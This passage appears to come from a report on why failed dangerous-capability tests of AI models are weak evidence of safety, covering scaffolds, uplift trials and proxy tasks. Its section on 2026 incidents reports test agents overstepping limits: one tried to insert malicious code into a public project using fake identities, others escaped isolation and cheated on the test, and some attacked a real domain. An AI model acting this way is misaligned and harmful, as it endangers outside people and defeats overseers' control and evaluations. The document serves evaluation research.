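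| Code execution | Too low: the model can't check whether its work runs | Too high for an attacker who can use only a chat window |
| Specialist software | Too low: the model must do by hand what a program does well | Too high if the software is restricted or costly |
| Other AI models | Too low: several models can divide the work or check each other | Too high for an attacker who can't get or coordinate them |
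| Private data, such as a stolen password | Too low: the model must first find a way around the gap | Too high for an attacker who would have to steal the data |
| Running time | Too low: the model can't finish long tasks | Too high if the attacker must finish before defenders react |
| Fine-tuning | Too low: training could bring out more skill | Too high for an attacker who can only send prompts |

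Evaluators have tried for some time to give models the tools a person would use. AISI (2024) let models run Python code, use a command line and edit files, and for harder capture-the-flag exercises it added the kind of specialist software that human contestants use. In biology, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, an earlier Anthropic model with access to bioinformatics tools matched and sometimes outperformed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. A written test of the same model could easily have missed this ability.

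Access to private data, such as a stolen password, can determine whether a model's attack succeeds. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests in which Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, had 18 models attack a computer network. In the easier version, which provided a stolen employee login, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt, and three other models also took full control. In the harder version, which provided no login, only Claude Mythos succeeded. An evaluator who ran only the harder version would have missed that three of the 17 models that failed could take over the network with a stolen login.

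Outside testers are often short of time. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security company Irregular, puts the usual turnaround for the company's pre-release tests at 48 to 72 hours, while the attacker in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template has several weeks. Evaluators can run thousands of simulations in parallel, but that doesn't let any single run last a month, however large its token budget.

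Most tests differ from an attack in several of these ways at once. If a test withholds the internet but supplies a login, evaluators can't tell from those differences alone whether the score overstates or understates what a given attacker could do. They would have to vary one tool or type of access at a time and measure the effect.

### From 5% to 100% on Meta's benchmark

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included tests of whether language models could find and exploit flaws in how programs use memory. None of the models did well. Meta concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their present state.

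Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. The model received the full source code of a small program and had to reply with one input that would make the program misbehave. It could not write out any reasoning, nor could it try an input, see what happened and correct a near miss. Human researchers work by repeatedly guessing and checking.

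Glazunov and Brand re-ran the tests with their own framework, Project Naptime, which let the model reason at length and take up to 16 steps. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts, and use a debugger to watch the program run. The framework automatically checked the answers the model reported.

The table gives average scores on one of the two groups of tests, in which the model had to exploit a flaw called a buffer overflow. A full solution scored 1 and a partial one scored less.

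| Model | Meta's set-up, 1 attempt | Meta's set-up, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Glazunov and Brand made these measurements themselves. Meta had reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, the "5%" in the usual account of this case. The rise to 100% came partly from tools and partly from repetition, but repetition alone raised the score much less. In Meta's set-up, 20 attempts raised it only to 0.20. Every success was partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts.

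The wording of the task also mattered. Meta's prompt didn't say that the model had to exploit a memory flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. When they added one sentence explaining it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts. The added sentence is a kind of hint, but a fair one, since an attacker would know their goal.

Gains were smaller on the second group of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's report and 0.76 over 20 attempts with Naptime. But Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects memory errors more reliably, and they noticed that many of the test programs had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. After they removed that solution, the score over 20 attempts was 0.32 with the error detector alone and 0.55 with the full framework. Before that correction, doubling the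 limit from 16 steps to 32 had raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76.

A perfect score still did not show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, and the model knew how its input would reach the program. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is finding the right place to look in a large system and working out what an attacker could control there. They thought language-model tools would have to improve substantially before they affected security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion about the models of 2024 may therefore have been right, but the low scores were poor evidence for it, because one of them came from a model that could pass all the buffer overflow tests.

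### A score belongs to a model and its set-up

It makes little sense to ask what GPT-4 Turbo's score on these tests "really" was. The score depends on the model *M* and on the affordances *A* that it has, and we can write it as *s*(*M*, *A*). The attacker equivalence step then requires

*s*(*M*, *A*_attacker) ≤ *s*(*M*, *A*_test).

Giving a model every tool an attacker has may not produce its best score, because the model also has to manage those tools. On the corrected crash tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 in one attempt with only the error detector and 0.22 with the full Naptime framework. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on the buffer overflow tests, and Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a complex set-up. Evaluators should therefore try both simple and elaborate set-ups and use the best score, since an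 attacker can leave out a tool that confuses the model.

A change of set-up can also reverse the order of two models. Over 20 attempts in Meta's set-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02. The GPT models' answers varied more, so they found partial solutions more often. With Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99. This is a problem for the practice, described by the Frontier Model Forum, of not testing a model further if it scores below an older one already considered safe. Judged by Meta's set-up, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have looked safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

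Booz Allen's 2026 ranking had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of the 18 models, scoring 13 against 80 for Claude Mythos. The firm then paired Sonnet 5 with cheap attack software, and according to The Next Web this undid the ranking. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set under controlled conditions, but they consider it unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. The same caution applies when the tasks stay the same but the tools change.

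New scaffolds also keep appearing after a model's release. Naptime overturned Meta's result within the year. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how Google's researchers then used Naptime's successor to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the flawed version reached users. The system was based around Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on the buffer overflow tests in Meta's set-up. The discovery was guided, since the approach relies on looking for variants of flaws that people have already reported. But the flaw was in real software, which partly addresses Glazunov and Brand's doubt about small test programs.

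A developer can't test a model with a scaffold that nobody has built yet, so a failure shows only that the model failed with the tools available on the date of the test. The model needs retesting once a much better scaffold appears. If the new result is bad, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can learn from a new test what it has released, but it can't take the model back. Some old failures hold up better than others when tools improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored low after the same change of tools that greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores, which is some evidence that the weaker model's failures reflected its own limits.

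### Internet access and the incidents of 2026

Nearly every attacker uses the internet, and Irregular argues that threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without it. AISI gave agents open internet access in its cyber ranges so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block misuse, to measure the models' full ability.

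In July 2026 some agents used this access against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

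In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so the agents had not broken out of their test environment.

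AISI gives several causes for this behavior. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, though some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and its monitoring wasn't designed to follow the evaluation in real time. AISI could not say whether or when the agents understood they were acting in the real world.

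The incident also shows how hard it is to control what a test measures. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. Those later agents had help that AISI had not planned, and their runs were no longer independent of the earlier ones. A failure would also not be evidence of inability if the prompt had made the task appear impossible. Real attackers deceive people to get into systems, so a test that rightly forbids deceiving people leaves out a route attackers would use.

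The incident was one of several that summer. According to CSIS, the OpenAI models that escaped their isolated environment during an internal evaluation also obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. In one exercise at Irregular, the fictional company name matched a real internet domain. The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, but in a handful of runs models attacked the real domain, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. They exploited weaknesses there, extracted login details and reached a live database. Irregular had not intended those runs to have internet access. According to Irregular, such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, which makes them hard to find in logs full of legitimate test attacks.

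AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, it had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed its test design, and it could resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Evaluators now have to justify internet access each time, whereas the cyber ranges used to allow it by default. In a follow-up later that month, AISI (2026) set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

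OpenAI said it would assess outside testers' requests to turn on internet access for its models, according to the news site CyberScoop. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would also stop its most advanced models from using the internet during training.

These precautions seem justified, but they weaken the evidence from failed tests. A model that fails in a sealed environment may have failed only because it lacked a program that any attacker could download in a minute. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping local copies of common tools and documentation, or by allowing connections only to approved sites. AISI says its new controls are meant to preserve realism. To estimate how much the remaining restrictions affect scores, evaluators could run low-risk exercises with and without open internet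 access and compare the results. They can't safely let a model deceive real strangers, and simulated people may be easier or harder to fool.

### Tests that give the model more than an attacker has

Tests can also give a model advantages that real attackers may lack. Meta's benchmark supplied the whole source code, although an attacker may have only the finished program. AISI's earlier ranges had no defenders and started the model inside the network, so it never had to break in. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Capture-the-flag exercises simplify the attack even more. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons the institute began to build its own ranges.

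Testing a model on known flaws can also help it. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, many established benchmarks depend on documented vulnerabilities. A model may have seen a description of the flaw in training, or may find one online if it has internet access.

When a test gives the model help that an attacker wouldn't have, a pass is less alarming and a failure is more reassuring. Suppose an attack requires entering a network, moving through it and extracting data, and evaluators give the model free entry. If the model still can't move through the network, the attack would fail however good the model is at breaking in, unless the attacker can do that step without the model. But this help doesn't make up for everything the test withholds. A model that fails because it has no debugger would probably fail even if the test removed the target's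 defenses.

Whether a test is generous also depends on the target. The real domain in Irregular's incident lacked several common security practices, and most leading models exploited it easily. An undefended network may be a fair test of the threat from an attacker who will accept any victim.

Newer tests take some of the help away. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set route to follow. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. AISI built a cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards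 disabled, solved it in every completed run and found routes that AISI had not put there.

Passing under these conditions is much stronger evidence of danger than passing on a planted flaw, but failing is weaker evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, yet it solved about one in six of the hard challenges on real systems in FrontierCyber, so its failures on Zero Energy don't prove inability.

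## People working with a model over days or weeks

Evaluators usually test a model alone, but an attacker can work alongside it. The attacker equivalence step depends on the assumption that a person using the model would fail the proxy task just as the model did. That assumption is wrong if the person can do the part the model failed. For example, Mythos Preview first failed AISI's "Cooling Tower" exercise in the ordinary office network, but an attacker who could get through that network unaided might have wanted help only with the industrial systems.

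A person who works with a model for days can choose the goal, check each result, supply missing knowledge and start again after a failure. When a model answers a fixed set of questions, nobody asks a follow-up question or points out a mistake. In an autonomous run, the model may recover from errors that its tools reveal, such as a program crash, but nobody helps if it chooses a poor approach or lacks a fact that it can't look up.

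Vaccaro and colleagues argue that fixed question sets cannot capture harms that emerge through sustained interaction. They recommend that uplift studies vary how familiar participants are with the model and how often they can return to it, because people learn and adapt. In several of the studies below, a person and a model together did no better than the model alone, and in some cases they did much worse.

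### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the whole task, it succeeds alone with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

Now suppose a person checks the work and repairs half of the errors. Each step then goes right 95% of the time, and the chance of success becomes

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

The effect grows with the length of the task. With 30 steps, the model alone succeeds about 4% of the time, and the same person raises this to about 21%. If evaluators ran this task ten times without a person, they would have a 65% chance of seeing no successes. They could easily conclude that the model can't do a task it would complete one time in five under fairly poor supervision.

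This calculation flatters the person, who never replaces a right step with a wrong one. Let *p* be the model's chance of getting a step right, *r* the share of its errors that the person repairs, and *h* the share of its correct steps that the person spoils. Over *n* steps, the chance of success is

[*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]^*n*.

If the person in the ten-step example also spoils 5% of the correct steps, the chance of success is about 37%, barely better than the model's 35% alone. Someone who spoils more than about 5.6% of the correct steps makes the result worse than the model's alone. This limit gets stricter as models improve. If the model gets 99% of steps right, a person who repairs half of its errors makes the result worse if they spoil more than about one correct step in 200.

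### Different skills

A person and a model that both fail alone can also succeed by dividing the work. Suppose the model gets each of the first nine steps of a ten-step task right 90% of the time but can never do the tenth. The person can always do the tenth but gets each of the others right only 30% of the time. The model alone never succeeds, and the person alone succeeds about twice in 100,000 attempts. If the model does the first nine steps and the person does the tenth, they succeed 39% of the time. Evaluators could run the model alone thousands of times without seeing any sign that the two can succeed together.

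More generally, if *mᵢ* is the model's chance of getting step *i* right and *hᵢ* is the person's, and each step goes to whichever of them is better at it, their chance of success is

max(*m*₁, *h*₁) × max(*m*₂, *h*₂) × … × max(*mₙ*, *hₙ*).

If each step goes to whichever of the person and the model is better at it, their chance of completing the task is at least as high as either would have alone. But the person has to know which steps to hand over, and that may take as much expertise as doing the steps.

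Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a biology red-teaming exercise with more than a dozen specialists. They found that the model could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session, but was much worse at judgement. It favoured complicated approaches over simple practical ones, stated speculation as confidently as established fact, and tended to build on a user's flawed assumptions without questioning them.

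Several of these experts independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. That would be worrying, since it suggests that the model can fill whatever gap an attacker has. But one of them cautioned that people may fail to recognise errors outside their own field. Both explanations could be partly right. Asking users how helpful they found the model can't separate the two, but having independent graders mark the finished work can.

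The weakness in judgement has lasted through several releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports no improvement on several of the weaknesses the company had found in Mythos 5.1. An experienced scientist is a natural partner for these models because he or she has the judgement they lack. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, although it judged the model to be below its threshold for new kinds of weapon.

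### Novices who did worse than the model alone

Novices are less able to supply what a model lacks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico") and came from eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with the models and without them. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, took on longer tasks, and each worked either only with the models or only without them. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

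The assisted novices could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers. These novices did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for the internet-only group. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test the averages were 0.413 and 0.104.

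Zhang and colleagues describe the overall result as 4.16 times greater accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the probability. After adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, and might have done better with more time.

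Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio would count all this as a large gain. They propose a second measure, the synergy ratio, to show whether the person and the model achieve more together than the better of the two does alone:

*S* = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (the higher of people's performance without it and the model's performance alone).

If *S* is below 1, people alone or the model alone did better than the two together. The table divides the assisted novices' score by the score of the model working alone, using the average model for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the best model for the others.

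| Question set | Novices with models | Model alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 | 1.32 |

On most of the question sets with a comparison, the assisted novices did worse than the best model alone. This is more striking because the models alone had no long autonomous run on these sets and answered each question without worked examples. A novice who copied the best model's answers to the molecular biology questions would have scored about twice as high as the novices who worked with several models.

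Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception, but its ratio of 1.32 is weak evidence that the novices themselves added anything. They could also search the web, and a few came across the exam's questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured tasks, which may still be true.

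The novices' behaviour may explain the low ratios. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In terms of the ten-step example, the novices may have spoiled correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. They also had a poor sense of when they were right. When assisted novices reported complete confidence, they scored only about 0.45 on average.

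The assisted novices' scores rose over time on most of the question sets, while the internet-only group's hardly changed. A shorter study would therefore have found less uplift, and a longer one might have found more.

The models gave no measurable help on one set, a long virology design task, where the internet-only group averaged 0.582 and the assisted group 0.534. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and they had given both groups the key scientific paper, so neither had to find it. The similar scores don't prove that the models were useless here. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a separate equivalence test before anyone concludes from a non-significant difference that a model is safe.

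### Trained biologists with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026, recruited people with much more relevant training. In one, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve participants used a helpful-only version of the model, six had only the internet, and the model also made five attempts alone.

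Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the internet-only group. Ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. But Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0, so Anthropic found no sign that the typical biologist improved on the model's own work. The best assisted protocol had two critical failures and the model's best had three, but with twelve people and only five model runs, that difference could easily be luck.

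Nobody produced a complete protocol. By the formula for zero successes, twelve failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22% among similar biologists, so the trial can't show that they would almost never succeed.

How close these protocols were to working depends on how well the next reader can repair their errors. Suppose a protocol has four critical errors and the reader's chances of fixing each are equal and independent. A reader with a 50% chance of fixing each error would fix all four about 6% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would do so about 66% of the time. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a draft that is useless to a novice may be valuable to a specialist. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts.

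In the second trial, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic scenario on paper. Outside experts found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. They also found that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Those plans could not have worked because of the goal the participant had chosen, and a more capable model that also left the idea unchallenged would only have made them more detailed.

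According to Anthropic, no participant, and no model working alone, produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. This suggests that expertise mattered a great deal, although the comparison is not quite fair, because the experts in the red-teaming exercise rated the feasibility of their own scenarios, whereas independent graders marked the biologists' plans.

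### Teams with 16 hours

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often used the models badly. When testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tried to avoid this by pairing each of five PhD-level biologists with someone skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

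Teams with specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which teams those were. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting technical details, such as a tradeoff between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. With five teams, the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model can supply most of the specialist expertise that someone with general scientific training lacks.

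Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. These errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures the model had guessed. The model readily revised its plans when challenged, so users often needed to know only enough to ask the right question to correct it.

Experts can still disagree sharply about how much a model helps. Of three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it the lowest possible score. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. A group that small would be a serious limitation, because the result depends so heavily on the user.

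The exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November was larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated report overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts.

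These results are compatible because they measure different things. The model saved the teams a lot of time, but their plans probably would not have worked. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. When participants said "impossible," they therefore seem to have meant impossible in two days, and an attacker with several weeks might have produced the same report without the model.

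An inability argument depends on the feasibility score. A low score after 16 hours is some evidence that the teams could not do the task, but weaker evidence that a team with two months could not. The participants had no chance to carry out their plans and learn from what went wrong, and they reported operational problems with the software that did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around these models' failings and doubts that this kind of exercise will give advance warning.

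### Scientists whom Anthropic blocked

Trials recruit volunteers who have no wish to cause harm, but a little evidence exists about users who might. Anthropic announced on 10 September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

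The most useful detail is that the users were scientists. Threat models often start from a novice, but a trained user could correct a model's errors of judgement. If such people seek this help, a developer can't dismiss the risk as theoretical.

The announcement cannot show that the models gave these users an ability they lacked. Scientists might have found the same information in the literature, and work that could support a weapon may have a legitimate purpose. The announcement also cannot show how common such users are, because a company sees only those its monitoring catches. Monitoring would miss people who disguise their purpose or run a downloaded model on their own computers. Because Anthropic stopped the users it found, nobody knows what they would have achieved.

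### When the person makes the difference

A model's failure to finish a task on its own is poor evidence of how little it could help an attacker who can do the step it failed, or who would recognise its mistakes. Evaluators can test this by reading the record of the run to find where it went wrong, then supplying the missing piece. If the model then finishes the task, the original failure is reassuring only about attackers who couldn't have supplied that piece themselves.

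The person adds little when the model is better at every step and they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. This seems to have been true of many of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. The person also adds nothing if they and the model both lack the same skill. In the laboratory trial of models from mid-2025, for instance, access to a model had no significant effect on whether participants completed the work.

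Human help also matters less in programming, where a model can often check its own work, than in biology. An autonomous test is therefore more likely to understate what a skilled person could achieve with the model in biology than in programming.

If novices do poorly with a model's help, evaluators still need to test the model on its own, because an attacker could let it work alone and use whatever it produces. Evaluators should take the higher of the two scores. If both are low, and the novices had as much time and practice as an attacker would, the developer has good evidence of what novices can do with the model. To learn what trained attackers can do, it needs trials with trained people. Those trials have so far involved few participants and lasted about two working days.

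## Whether the harmful task is really harder than the proxy

Even if the assumptions about sampling, elicitation and attacker equivalence all hold, the developer must still assume that the harmful task is harder than the proxy to conclude that a model that fails the proxy would also fail the harmful task. People defend this assumption with claims about necessity, difficulty or correlation, but only claims about necessity are strong enough to support it.

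Barnett and Thiergart require a valid proxy to be necessary for the harmful task, meaning that anyone who can do the harmful task can also do the proxy. For instance, anyone who can read a Russian novel in the original must know the Cyrillic alphabet.

Often the evidence shows only that the proxy is easier for people. More people can drive a car than fly a plane, but some pilots can't drive, so failing a driving test doesn't show that someone can't fly. A correlation between performance on the two tasks is even weaker evidence. Students who do well in mathematics tend to do well in physics, but plenty do well in only one.

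### A hundred imagined models

Imagine that we could test 100 models on both the proxy and the harmful task, with these results:

| | Can do the harmful task | Cannot do the harmful task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the proxy | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Cannot do the proxy | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The correlation between the two abilities is

(40 × 40 − 15 × 5) / √(55 × 45 × 45 × 55) ≈ 0.62.

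Most researchers would call that a strong relationship. The proxy is also easier, since 55 models can do it and only 45 can do the harmful task. But 5 of the 45 models that fail the proxy (11%) can do the harmful task.

The correlation alone doesn't determine this figure. If 15 models could do only the harmful task and 5 could do only the proxy, the correlation would still be 0.62, but 27% of the models that failed the proxy would be dangerous. If 40 models could do both tasks, 24 only the proxy and 36 neither, the correlation would be almost the same, at 0.61, but no model that failed the proxy would be dangerous. An inability argument depends on how many models can do the harmful task but not the proxy.

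### Guttman scales

Social scientists call a set of tasks a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, if anyone who passes a harder task also passes every easier one. Running distances come close, because a person who can finish a marathon can almost certainly run five kilometres. If ten tasks form a perfect scale, only 11 of the 1,024 patterns of passes and failures can occur, and you can tell from a person's total score exactly which tasks they passed.

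Real data rarely fit perfectly, so researchers often accept a scale if the totals correctly predict at least 90% of the individual results. That standard is too loose for a safety argument. In the table of 100 models, the totals would correctly predict 95% of the results, but 11% of the models that fail the proxy can do the harmful task.

In a milder, probabilistic version, a more able person is more likely to pass each item but may still fail an easy one and pass a hard one. AI models seem to fit this version better. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview gives scores for three of its models on AI research tasks.

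| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (times faster) | 252 | 190 | 399 |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up language-model training (times faster) | 16.5 | 34 | 51.9 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% |
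| Internal suite of research tasks (score) | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

If a single ability governed all six tasks, the more able of two models would do at least as well on each, apart from chance. Mythos Preview was much more able than both older models and beat them on every task, as expected. But the pattern broke down for Opus 4.6, which was only slightly more able than its predecessor and beat it on three of the six tasks.

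These tasks come from Anthropic's rule-out tests for AI research ability. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up on the first task with eight hours of skilled human work. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 fell short of that speed-up, although the older Opus 4.5 had passed it. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speed-up, so at least some of the apparent unevenness came from elicitation.

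### Uneven profiles

In the same report, Anthropic describes a biosecurity test of whether a model could help someone get past the screening of DNA orders. Mythos Preview did worse on it than both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but it did better than Opus 4.6 on the company's other automated virology tests. It scored 0.81 against 0.79 and 0.94 against 0.91 on two long planning tasks, and 0.574 against 0.483 on a set of virology questions. A developer who used the screening test as its only proxy would have ranked Mythos Preview as safer than Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was the stronger model.

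A later result on the same test is a more direct argument that passing it isn't necessary for the dangerous ability. In September, Mythos 5.1 fell far short of even the "low concern" mark, but Anthropic still judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the results are a meaningful proxy for designs that would work, so the low scores may reflect the grading more than a gap in the models' skills.

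A model can also score lower because its style of answering has changed. On the first of the two planning tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 in June, below both Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 and the earlier Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that the grading scheme credited, and did not regard it as a loss of ability. This explanation is plausible, since Mythos 5 was stronger in most other respects, but it means that a more capable model can fall below a fixed threshold that a less capable one passed.

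Repairing software flaws can serve as a proxy for exploiting them, because it is safe and calls for much of the same knowledge, but a model could fail at repair and still be useful to an attacker. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complex flaws, and the models rarely produced a complete repair for any of them. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added fragile code that passed the checks without removing the cause. A successful repair had to block every known way in without changing how the program behaved, whereas an attacker needs only one way in and doesn't mind breaking the program.

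A study by the security company Echo also appears to show uneven skill. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. After filtering, 121 distinct potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one model.

Luck could produce the same pattern even if the models have no specialities. Suppose the three models were equally skilled and each had an independent 16% chance of finding any given issue. Among 121 issues found at least once, we would expect all three models to find about 1, exactly two models to find 19, and only one model to find 101. To separate specialities from luck, Echo would need to run the same model repeatedly and check whether its results overlap more than those of different models. Either way,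 one model's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that another model would miss it.

### Other routes to the same harm

Even a skill that one route to harm strictly requires may be unnecessary for the harm itself. Suppose there are three routes, which require the skills *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃. The true premise is then

if *H*, then *P*₁ or *P*₂ or *P*₃,

and the developer can conclude "not *H*" only if the model lacks all three skills. Failing one proxy closes one route.

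In cybersecurity, a proxy might test whether a model can find an unknown flaw in software. But an attacker can start from a flaw that has already been published and look for systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. A model that can't find new flaws could still help someone exploit published ones.

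The RNA design task that Anthropic calls "necessary but insufficient" has a similar limit. Anthropic describes designing new biological sequences as a common early step on many routes to harm, but some routes don't require it. Someone trying to reproduce a known agent would not have to design a new sequence, so a model's failure on this task would be reassuring only about threats that depend on new designs.

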